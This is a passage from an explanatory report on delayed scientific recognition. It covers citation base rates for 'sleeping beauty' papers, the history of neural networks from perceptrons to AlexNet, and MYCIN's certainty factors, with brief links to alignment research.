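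The 1988 counts fit this part of the equation well. In the less deep group, 276 papers had 21 to 30 citations after waking. If we use the middle of each range, the equation predicts about 30 papers in the next range and 6 in the one after. Van Raan counted 29 and 5.

The meaning of cs is less clear. The 2004 article describes the depth of sleep as an average number of citations a year, but uses cs for the total, such as 0 to 10 over ten years. The effect of a longer sleep depends on which one the equation uses. If cs is a yearly rate, doubling the length of sleep at the same rate divides N by 2^2.7, or about 6.5. If cs is a total, doubling the length of sleep at the same yearly rate also doubles cs, which nearly cancels the effect of the longer sleep, and N falls by only about 13%.

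His later papers show that cs is a yearly rate. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* defines the depth of sleep by a maximum citation rate. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, explicitly define cs as the citation rate during sleep and estimate the equation again for medicine, with exponents of −3.0, 1.8 and −6.1. They conclude that doubling the length of sleep makes an awakening about an order of magnitude rarer, though their exponent of −3.0 gives a factor of 8. A yearly rate also fits the 2004 article, which compared five-year sleeps with up to 5 citations and ten-year sleeps with up to 10, both at most one a year on average.

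Even so, N only counts the papers that woke. Anyone who wants to use the equation to set a waiting time first has to calculate the chance of waking, by dividing N by the number of papers that had slept that long, including those that never woke.

### The chance of waking

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports how many physics papers were neglected and how many of those were later recognized. A paper counts as asleep if it averages at most one citation a year, and as awake if it then averages at least five a year over the following five years. Of 2,051,175 papers asleep for five years, 2,355 woke, or about 1 in 870. Of 1,518,125 papers asleep for ten years, 488 woke, or about 1 in 3,100. The chance of waking was about 3.6 times lower after ten years than after five, a much smaller drop than the factor of 6.5 that the equation gives for the number of papers that wake. The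 two groups cover somewhat different publication years, because a longer sleep takes longer to observe.

Papers that receive a few citations during the sleep are much more likely to wake than papers that receive none. Among physics papers with no citations in five years, 52 of 862,401 woke, or about 1 in 17,000. Among those with none in ten years, 4 of 473,572 woke, or about 1 in 118,000. Sleeping beauties also come from prominent institutions. In physics, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the most, followed by Cambridge.

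The medical figures resemble those for physics. Van Raan and Winnink found that, after five quiet years, 5,247 papers woke within the next five years and 4,281,407 did not, a chance of about 1 in 800. They counted around 10,000 separate papers that woke after sleeping for five to 20 years, so the chance of waking at some point in that longer period was roughly 1 in 400.

They also counted how many medical papers from 1983 to 1987 woke after sleeps of different lengths:

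| Length of sleep (years) | Papers that woke |
|---|---|
| 5 | 410 |
| 10 | 144 |
| 15 | 39 |
| 20 | 43 |
| 25 | 41 |

If the 2004 equation held over this whole range, the count would fall by a factor of 77 between five and 25 years, to about 5 papers. The actual count was 41, and it hardly changed after year 15. One possible reason is that the medical literature grew by about 3% a year, which made five citations a year easier to get. The equation describes the first ten or 15 years of neglect much better than later years, and someone who has already waited 15 years learns little more from waiting another ten.

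Scientific citation counts can also miss use outside science. Of the 5,247 medical papers, 313 were cited in patents during their five-year sleep. The share of medical papers that woke after five years doubled from the early 1980s to the late 1990s, then stopped growing, and by 2007 was about the same as it had been twenty years earlier. Van Raan and Winnink suspect that easier access to publications halted the rise. That would be consistent with obscurity causing neglect, although a roughly constant fraction of papers still goes unnoticed at first.

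All these counts apply the same citation thresholds to fields with different citation habits. Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, instead divided each paper's yearly citations by the average for cited papers in its field. Among 5,371,589 articles from 1980 to 1990, they found 315 (about 1 in 17,000) that stayed below 0.4 times that average for years and then peaked late at more than 1.6 times the average.

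They also found 2,130 papers whose citations peaked early at more than twice the average, then fell below 0.4 times the average. By these definitions, such papers were almost seven times as common as papers that scientists recognized late. A formalism that drew interest at first and later lost it belongs with the papers that peaked early. Its early citations would exclude it from most counts of sleeping beauties, so the low rates above do not directly measure its chance of revival.

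### Sleeping beauties in computer science

In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) started with more than 2 million papers and kept the 178,383 that had at least 20 citations by 2011. They smoothed each paper's yearly citations over five years and counted it as a sleeping beauty if the smoothed figure stayed below 20% of the paper's peak for its first ten years. They found 5,086 sleeping beauties, or 2.85% of the papers they kept.

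That percentage is much higher than the others, mainly because the denominator excludes papers that never reached 20 citations. The test for neglect is also more lenient, since it compares a paper only with its own later success. Dey and his co-authors checked that none of the 5,086 papers had more than 50 citations in its first ten years. But that limit allows an average of five a year, the rate at which van Raan and Winnink call a medical paper awake.

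The result depends heavily on this choice of test. When Dey and his co-authors applied two other published definitions to the same papers, one produced 38,570 sleeping beauties and the other 169,209, or 95% of the whole set.

Sleeping beauties were rare in every field but most common in theory. They made up 0.69% of all papers in algorithms and theory, including rarely cited ones, compared with 0.60% in scientific computing, 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition, and 0.21% in artificial intelligence. Theory and scientific computing together accounted for about half of the 518 papers that took more than 30 years to wake.

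*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* uses a threshold like van Raan's and reports a lower rate for engineering and computer science combined. Of 1,155,532 papers that were quiet for ten years, 367 (about 1 in 3,100) averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten.

Dey and colleagues studied how the papers woke by identifying a prince for each one. From the papers that cited it within three years of its awakening, they chose the one that later papers most often cited together with it. They found that papers commonly woke either because somebody extended the method and the extended version became popular in the same area, or because people in other areas found a use for the original. For example, the prince of a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden causes behind a series of observations, is a 1990 tutorial on models for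 speech recognition.

Seventy-seven papers each got all their later citations from just one of the 24 areas of computer science in the data. About three quarters of these papers were in natural language and speech. Another 77 were cited in 20 or more areas, mostly for general-purpose methods such as an algorithm for calculating Fourier series.

This suggests that a formalism is more likely to be recognized late if it contains a method others can reuse. The evidence is limited, though, because Dey and his co-authors did not check whether papers that succeeded early were less likely to contain such methods.

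Some of the individual cases are also doubtful. One of their six examples of highly cited sleeping beauties is "An architecture for differentiated services", dated 1978. The well-known internet specification of that name came out in 1998, so its twenty years of neglect are almost certainly a database error. They also describe Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index for science as asleep until Jon Kleinberg cited it in a 1999 paper on web search. Computer scientists may have ignored the proposal, but Garfield had been publishing the index since the 1960s.

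### Predicting which papers will wake

Dey and his co-authors also trained a program to pick out sleeping beauties early. It used 14 features of each paper, including its authors' publication records, where it was published and the range of areas that had cited it so far, but did not evaluate the paper's argument. They tested the program on 2,300 sleeping beauties and 2,300 other papers, all from 1960 to 1980, using information available in 1980.

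The program flagged 1,046 of the sleeping beauties and 380 of the other papers, so its precision (the share of flagged papers that were sleeping beauties) was 73%. Its recall (the share of sleeping beauties that it flagged) was 45%.

The program's precision depends on the share of sleeping beauties, which was half in the sample but is 2.85% in the full set. Of 10,000 papers from the full set, about 285 would be sleeping beauties, and the program would flag about 130 of them. It would also flag 16.5% of the other 9,715, or about 1,605. About 7.5% of the 1,735 flagged papers would therefore be sleeping beauties, which is still more than twice the share in the full set.

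The share of sleeping beauties must be higher among papers from 1960 to 1980 alone, since they have had longer to be neglected and then recognized. If it were 10%, about 23% of flagged papers would be sleeping beauties. But the set contains only papers that eventually got 20 citations, and nobody can know at publication which papers will. Sleeping beauties are about 0.25% of the original 2 million papers. If the program's error rates were the same across all of those, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged papers would be a sleeping beauty.

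Dey and his co-authors describe the 1980 test as prediction immediately after publication, but the oldest papers in it were already 20 years old. By 1995, precision had risen to 80% in the balanced sample. At a true share of 2.85%, precision would still be only about 10%, and some of the papers had already been recognized by then.

Bornmann and colleagues examined features such as page counts and similarly concluded that delayed recognition is unpredictable. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports no easy way to detect it early. These results support premise 2, but only for automatic screening.

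### Slower recognition of novel papers

Delays of a few years are much more common than long ones, and they affect some kinds of work more than others. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, which has the same title, 11% of papers were novel.

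Over a long enough period, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most cited 1% in their field and year, according to an account of the study on Social Science Space. They were also riskier, with citation counts spread 15% more widely. If an ordinary paper has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the top 1%, odds 40% higher raise it to about 1.4 in 100, so even a highly novel paper will almost certainly not get there.

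Novel papers also took longer to be recognized. *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), a London School of Economics blog article, reports that moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be top cited only when citations were counted over at least nine years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of average citations) 18% lower than comparable papers did.

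This is a reason not to rely on citations from the first two or three years when judging a formalism that combines ideas from separate fields, such as game theory and machine learning. It supports a delay of about a decade, but not one of 35 years, and it does not show that a novel paper with no readers after nine years has better prospects than any other.

### "Myth" and "not exceptional"

Glänzel and Garfield call delayed recognition a myth, while Ke and his co-authors call it "not exceptional". The main rates show how both descriptions can fit the evidence:

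| Study | Papers in the denominator | Number recognized late | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan | All articles from 1988 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | All articles from 1980 to 1990 | 315 | 0.6 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | All papers from 1980 | 60 | 1.3 |
| *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* | Physics papers quiet for ten years | 488 | 3.2 |
| *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* | Physics papers quiet for five years | 2,355 | 11.5 |
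| Van Raan and Winnink | Medical papers quiet for five years | 5,247 | 12.2 |
| Dey and colleagues | Computer science papers with at least 20 citations | 5,086 | 285 |

The highest rate is more than 500 times the lowest. The studies set different thresholds for neglect and later success, and they calculate their rates over different groups of papers. Differences between fields probably explain little of the gap. For a formalism that has already been quiet for five or ten years, the closest match is the rates for quiet papers. The rate for computer science papers with at least 20 citations leaves out papers that never succeeded, and the formalism may turn out to be one of those.

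Glänzel and Garfield set a high threshold for delayed recognition and calculated its rate among all papers from 1980. They were also defending the use of citation counts to evaluate scientists, and for that purpose an exception rate of 1.3 in 10,000 hardly matters. Ke and his co-authors set no threshold and included only cited papers. They use "not exceptional" to mean that no gap separates extreme scores from ordinary ones, without implying that high scores are common.

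Even a small rate produces many cases in a large literature. A rate of 1.3 per 10,000 would give about 2,900 cases among the 22.4 million papers that Ke and his co-authors studied. Anyone can therefore compile a long list of late successes even though nearly all neglected papers stay neglected, and the length of such a list does not show how likely a neglected paper is to be recognized.

Some published totals follow from a chosen cut-off, so they are not base rates. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports 36,847 sleeping beauties because it defines them as the top 1% by beauty coefficient among about 3.7 million highly cited papers. Hu, Chen and Cui (2023), in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, compared the citation histories of 5,245 highly cited AI papers with that of Einstein's 1905 paper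 on Brownian motion. They report 52 sleeping beauties among the closest 1% and 262 among the closest 5%. Those numbers are 1% and 5% of 5,245, so the method would have produced them even if no AI paper had been neglected.

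## Neural networks: rejected, kept alive, vindicated

Citation counts show how rarely neglected papers gain recognition later, but not what critics thought was wrong with them. Testing premise 2, that competent judges could not tell good neglected work from bad, requires a case in which the judges wrote down their reasons, as critics of neural networks did. A neural network is a system of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that people train on examples instead of programming with rules. Around 1970 most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, but the leading AI systems now use them.

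### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s to recognize images. Its basic unit multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version, the Mark I, in which 400 photoelectric cells took in the image and electric motors changed the weights.

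The perceptron learned by correcting its errors. If it output 0 when the right answer was 1, it raised the weights on the active inputs, and if it output 1 when the right answer was 0, it lowered them. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Rosenblatt's main theoretical result was that if any setting of the weights sorts the examples correctly, the machine will find one after a finite number of corrections.

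For some tasks, however, no correct setting exists. Training could change only the weights leading into the output unit, and a single unit of this kind is quite limited.

### Exclusive or

The simplest task beyond a single threshold unit is "exclusive or", or XOR, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

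1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts condition 4, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all the conditions.

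Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
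| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers already knew by 1961 that single-layer networks were limited. Olazaran quotes a review from that year in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the problem. Hawkins added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between.

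### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, shows that its theorems are about machines that already have a layer of hidden units, with only the output unit learning. Many later accounts, including that of Cardon and colleagues, instead summarize the book as a proof that neural networks cannot compute XOR. The machines in the theorems are appealing because each hidden unit can use a small part of the image while the output unit combines the results. Minsky and Papert asked which tasks a machine can do in this way. They defined a task's order as the smallest number k for which some machine can do the task with each hidden unit using at most k points of the image.

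One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether the number of marked points is odd. With two points, this is XOR. They proved that at least one hidden unit must receive input from every point in the image, so a machine computing parity over the Mark I's 400 cells would need a unit with 400 inputs.

The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are marked. Averaging the machine's weights over every rearrangement of the points therefore doesn't change its answers. After averaging, the total at the output unit depends only on the number of marked points, n, and is a polynomial in n whose degree is at most the order. Because parity changes each time n increases by 1, the total must cross the threshold 400 times as n goes from 0 to 400. The polynomial's degree, and therefore the order, must be at least 400.

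The theorem still allows a perceptron to compute parity with 400 hidden units that each take the whole image as input. Unit k fires when at least k points are marked, and the units' output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If n points are marked, units 1 to n fire, and their weights add up to 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even. So the theorem only rules out computing parity from small parts of the image, but working from small parts was what made the perceptron attractive.

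Another task was connectedness, deciding whether all the marked points form a single piece. Suppose each hidden unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. This is XOR again, with the two changes as inputs, and essentially the same four inequalities show that such a network can't solve it. An ordinary serial program can solve the problem while storing only two locations in the image.

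Minsky and Papert's theorems were right, but they had no theorem about networks with several trained layers, only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem for such networks. The judgement was wrong, but a careful reader in 1969 could see that it was a guess. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* sets the book's correct results beside the false conclusions people drew from them, such as turning "no known efficient learning algorithm" for multilayer networks into "no learning algorithm exists".

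Rosenblatt's colleague David Block made a similar objection in a 1970 review. He wrote that researchers had studied the simple perceptron first because it was manageable, and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That reply is fair if the aim is to imitate human vision, but weak if it is to build a useful machine.

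### How the controversy closed

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the mathematics in *Perceptrons* did not force researchers to abandon neural networks. In his view, the official reading of the book took hold because symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was becoming the established approach and needed legitimacy. Money and institutions did favour symbolic AI. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, from 1964 to 1974.

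But the interviews in Olazaran's earlier thesis also support a more technical explanation. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a good training rule for single-layer networks and spent years looking for one that worked with more layers. Widrow remembered it roughly as "We tried, and tried, and tried." Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive antennas, where the single-layer rule worked very well. A team at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to train a second layer, ran out of money, and moved into robotics in about 1966. Both groups had left neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book cannot have made them leave.

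Rosenblatt kept working on a machine meant to see, hear and speak, but could not get the money for a large project. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time because nobody had the means to build a useful one. If Yovits was right, funders made a sound decision when they refused to pay for bigger perceptrons in the 1960s, even though the belief that multilayer networks would lead nowhere was false. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

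The simpler story, in which one book killed the field, came partly from Minsky, who said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons until the book "put a stop to those". Neural networks were popular again when Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He admitted that he had felt some hostility and had thought neural networks were wasting research money, but said that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do. Olazaran treats this kind of revision as further evidence that the results had always been open to more than one reading.

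Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg, Kunihiko Fukushima, Geoffrey Hinton and others also worked on neural networks in the 1970s, after the field's supposed death, mostly in Europe and Japan or in departments of psychology and neuroscience. A 1973 review of AI commissioned by the British government gave such work about as much attention as symbolic AI. The approach was dormant within American AI, but a few researchers elsewhere were enough to keep it going.

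### Training the hidden layers

To train a hidden layer, one has to know how far each of its weights is to blame for a wrong answer. The examples give a correct output for the whole network but not for any hidden unit. Thresholds make this harder, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect at all and then suddenly flips the unit. Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, has four steps:

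1. Replace each threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.
2. Run an example through the network and measure the error.
3. Work backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how quickly the error would change with each weight.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more examples.

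Suppose an input of 1 reaches a single hidden unit through a weight w₁ = 0, and the hidden unit reaches the output through a weight w₂ = 1. The hidden unit applies the curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to its total input z. Here z = 0, where the curve has height 0.5 and slope 0.25. The output is therefore 0.5, which is 0.5 too low if the right answer is 1.

We measure the error as half the square of this gap. Raising w₂ reduces the error at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the gap times the hidden unit's value. Raising w₁ reduces it at a rate of 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125, the gap times w₂ times the slope of the curve. The second product includes w₂ because the hidden unit affects the output only through that connection. Adding 0.25 to w₂ and 0.125 to w₁ moves the output from 0.5 to about 0.66.

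One backward pass gives these rates for every weight in the network. Estimating them by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million weights.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) credits Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974, Yann LeCun in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first version to 1963.

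Werbos's experience is the most direct evidence on premise 2. By his account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, while a doctoral student at Harvard, and explained that smooth units offered a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky was not interested. When Olazaran later interviewed him, Minsky remembered the idea and said he had thought it impractical because it typically needed 100,000 repetitions, computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, and the process could get stuck at a setting that no small change would improve. He still believed it could not learn anything difficult.

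So a highly competent judge saw the missing training method and still rejected it. His point about how much computing the method needed was sound and helps explain the long wait that followed. His claim about what it could learn was another wrong guess.

Werbos's thesis committee thought the neural network version of his method too slight for a doctorate, and he applied the method to political forecasting instead. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing his own version, although Werbos suspects that the idea had spread by word of mouth. If Rumelhart was right, this resembles the case of Romans's supergravity paper, in which others rediscovered a neglected idea without its author's help.

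Papert described a network of the new kind that learned XOR in 2,232 training cycles, or 558 for each of the four input pairs. The result showed that hidden layers could learn but gave little reason to expect them to do anything useful. He wrote that claims of powerful new network mechanisms were "seriously exaggerated".

### Data, graphics processors and the hardware lottery

A result in 2012 changed many minds. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A computer vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled error rates of about 27% for the best rivals and 17% for AlexNet. Asked whether such models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, LeCun reportedly answered that they were "exactly the same". He was exaggerating,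 since AlexNet also used newer training techniques, but its basic design and use of backpropagation were old.

The new ingredients were the data and the hardware. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a machine can split into many simple operations and do at the same time. Hooker explains that ordinary processors were poor at this because they work through instructions in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, can do many such operations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

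Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, for example, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

The hardware lottery explains the years from 1986 to 2012 better than those before. In the 1960s, Widrow did not know how to train a second layer, and faster computers would not have solved that problem. It is also hard to show that hardware decided any particular case because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different machines. The history of neural networks is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades, but much weaker evidence that other abandoned ideas would have succeeded on the right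 hardware.

The need for several ingredients also makes waiting times hard to forecast. In 1986, an observer who thought the training method was the only obstacle might have expected success within a few years, but it took another 26.

Specialized chips may now make it harder for unusual ideas to catch up. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips AI developers prefer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers, the dominant design for language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. An alignment formalism that applies only to another kind of AI system could be neglected for the same reason, even if its theorems are good.

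### Rejection or neglect?

Minsky estimated that several thousand papers on the perceptron appeared before 1969, so it was not a sleeping beauty. Its critics had read the work, and Minsky himself had built a neural network as a student.

Researchers were applying the 1986 version of backpropagation to a wide range of problems by the end of the decade, so it was not a sleeping beauty either. Werbos's thesis, which Rumelhart described as "entirely hidden", is a better candidate.

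The 1997 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design for sequences such as text, is a less clear case of delayed recognition. Van Noorden (2025), in *Science's Golden Oldies*, ranks it as the tenth most cited reference in papers published in 2023, with between 2,394 and 12,355 citations that year depending on the database. A high count 26 years after publication could follow either a long period of few citations or steady growth. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the LSTM paper, says that some other old AI papers get less recognition than they should, partly because they proposed ideas before anyone could use them.

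Cardon and colleagues compared citations of neural network and symbolic AI publications in the Web of Science. Symbolic publications were cited more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural network publications overtook them in the mid-1990s. The result depends on which search terms are assigned to each approach, but it suggests that neural networks had recovered in the literature more than 15 years before AlexNet impressed computer vision researchers.

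Neural networks are therefore mainly a case of rejection, and the rates for quiet papers are weak evidence about them. A suitable base rate would be the share of well-known, rejected research programmes that later succeeded.

### The length of the wait

The wait was anywhere from 12 to 54 years, depending on where one starts and stops counting:

| Starting point | Years to backpropagation's success (1986) | Years to AlexNet (2012) |
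|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | 28 | 54 |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | 17 | 43 |
| Linnainmaa's method, 1970 | 16 | 42 |
| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | 12 | 38 |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 0 | 26 |

The 17-year figure is the right one for judging Minsky and Papert's guess, because by 1986 multilayer networks could clearly learn things that single-layer ones could not. The 43-year figure measures how long networks took to beat the best alternatives on a major image-recognition test. It overstates how long the mathematical error took to correct, because it includes a long wait for data and hardware.

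### What an early judge could have seen

Someone assessing neural networks in 1971 had several reasons not to declare them dead. Rosenblatt's machine had worked on simple tasks. Widrow's training rule was finding uses in antennas and telephone equipment. Researchers had identified the main obstacle ten years earlier, and nobody had shown that it was permanent. A few people were still getting results, and at least one of them had a possible solution to that obstacle.

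Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute team, was nearly right about neural networks. He told Olazaran that when his group stopped working on them in 1965 or 1966, he still expected them to be useful someday but thought the group had gone about as far as it could. In this report's terms, he considered them dormant. He said this after the revival, so hindsight may have influenced his memory, but it fits what he wrote in 1965 about the lack of an efficient training method for layered machines.

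This counts against a strong version of premise 2. Competent judges could tell which objections were backed by proofs, but not whether or when anyone would overcome the obstacle. Promising signs like these also appear in programmes that fail. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, recalled often hearing researchers say that they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars.

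Once the training method existed, the remaining wait was somewhat easier to forecast. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain in real time would take about 100,000 times the power of the largest general-purpose computer. Computing costs had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected that much power to cost $3 million by about 2015. AlexNet appeared three years earlier than that but needed far less computing power than Sejnowski's target, so the close match in dates is partly luck. Still, he had recognized that computing power mattered and measured how fast its cost was falling.

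Early writers on AI safety also discounted neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected mainly that they were inscrutable and would be much harder to make safe than systems designed from the start to be mathematically tractable. He did not deny that they could work but, like nearly everyone else, he misjudged how soon they would succeed. When he was writing about them in 2008, their showpiece results included winning contests at recognizing simple handwritten digits.

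Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was an exception. He expected neural networks to reach human-level ability in the mid-2020s. He based this forecast partly on the growth of computing power and partly on discoveries in neuroscience, which turned out to matter much less.

The success of neural networks refuted Yudkowsky's forecast but not his safety objection, because a system can work well and still be hard to understand or control. The forecast still mattered for alignment research, because a formalism designed for tractable systems is less useful if companies build neural networks instead.

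## Probabilistic graphical models: an objection answered by a theorem

Alignment formalisms consist mostly of definitions and theorems, so probability is a closer historical match for them than Rosenblatt's perceptron, which was a machine that people could build and test. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most AI researchers thought probability was an impractical way for programs to handle uncertain facts, because it needed too much data and computation. By 1988, probabilistic graphical models, which combine probability with diagrams of which variables depend on which others, had removed much of that objection.

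### The objection

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to decide what to do by deducing sentences in formal logic. Others had suggested attaching a probability to each sentence. McCarthy and Hayes answered that the information for assigning such numbers "is not ordinarily available", so a formalism that required them "would be epistemologically inadequate". By their definition, a representation is epistemologically adequate if someone can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A list of particle positions is inadequate in this sense, even if the world consists of particles, because nobody could in practice use it to express the fact that John is at home.

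They also saw no clear way to give statements with quantifiers (words like "every" and "some") probabilities that match how strongly people believe those statements.

McCarthy and Hayes agreed that their formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, and objected only to putting a number on everything. They proposed logical operators like "normally" and "probably" for everyday exceptions, such as a phone call that fails because the line is down, but warned that these operators might prove useless.

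A related objection, which they did not make, is that probability needs too many numbers. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, explains it using the joint distribution, a table giving the probability of every combination of values. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so specifying 2ⁿ − 1 of them determines the last. Five variables need 31 numbers and 20 need 1,048,575. No doctor could supply a million probabilities, and no hospital has enough patients to estimate them all. Each new variable doubles the table, so a machine with a thousand times the memory could handle only about ten more variables.

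### Certainty factors

Researchers already knew one way to use probability that required few numbers. The "idiot Bayes" model assumes that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the symptoms are independent once the disease is known. For one yes-or-no disease and 19 yes-or-no symptoms, it needs 39 probabilities, one for the disease and two for each symptom. But the assumptions were often wrong.

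Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors in the mid-1970s as an alternative to standard probabilistic reasoning. They used the method in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections. An expert gives each rule of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis" a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measures how much the evidence should change one's belief in the hypothesis. Two factors supporting the same hypothesis, CF₁ and CF₂, combine into CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁CF₂. When one rule leads to another, the program multiplies their factors.

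Heckerman's later review, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates the method with a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes's neighbour Watson, a practical joker, calls to say he hears the alarm. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, also calls to report it. If the two calls support "the alarm is sounding" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, their combined factor is 0.95. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.94.

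Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and the radio reports one. This should make him less worried about burglars, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. Certainty factors give the opposite result. With a factor of 0.95 for the rule "if earthquake, then alarm", an earthquake supports a burglary with a factor of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, as strongly as both phone calls do. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't fix this, since the rule would also apply when nobody had phoned and the earthquake was irrelevant.

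Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what the certainty-factor method assumed. He started with a flaw in the original definition, which made the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and one piece of evidence has a certainty factor of 0.7 and another has −0.5. Applying them in that order gives a final probability of 0.41, while the reverse order gives 0.76.

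Heckerman therefore set the definition aside, kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. They turn out to depend on the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For supporting evidence, we can set CF = 1 − 1/λ. Then

CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁CF₂ = 1 − (1 − CF₁)(1 − CF₂) = 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂),

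so MYCIN's rule for combining evidence amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. Watson's 0.5 is a ratio of 2 and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 is a ratio of 10. Their product is 20, and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

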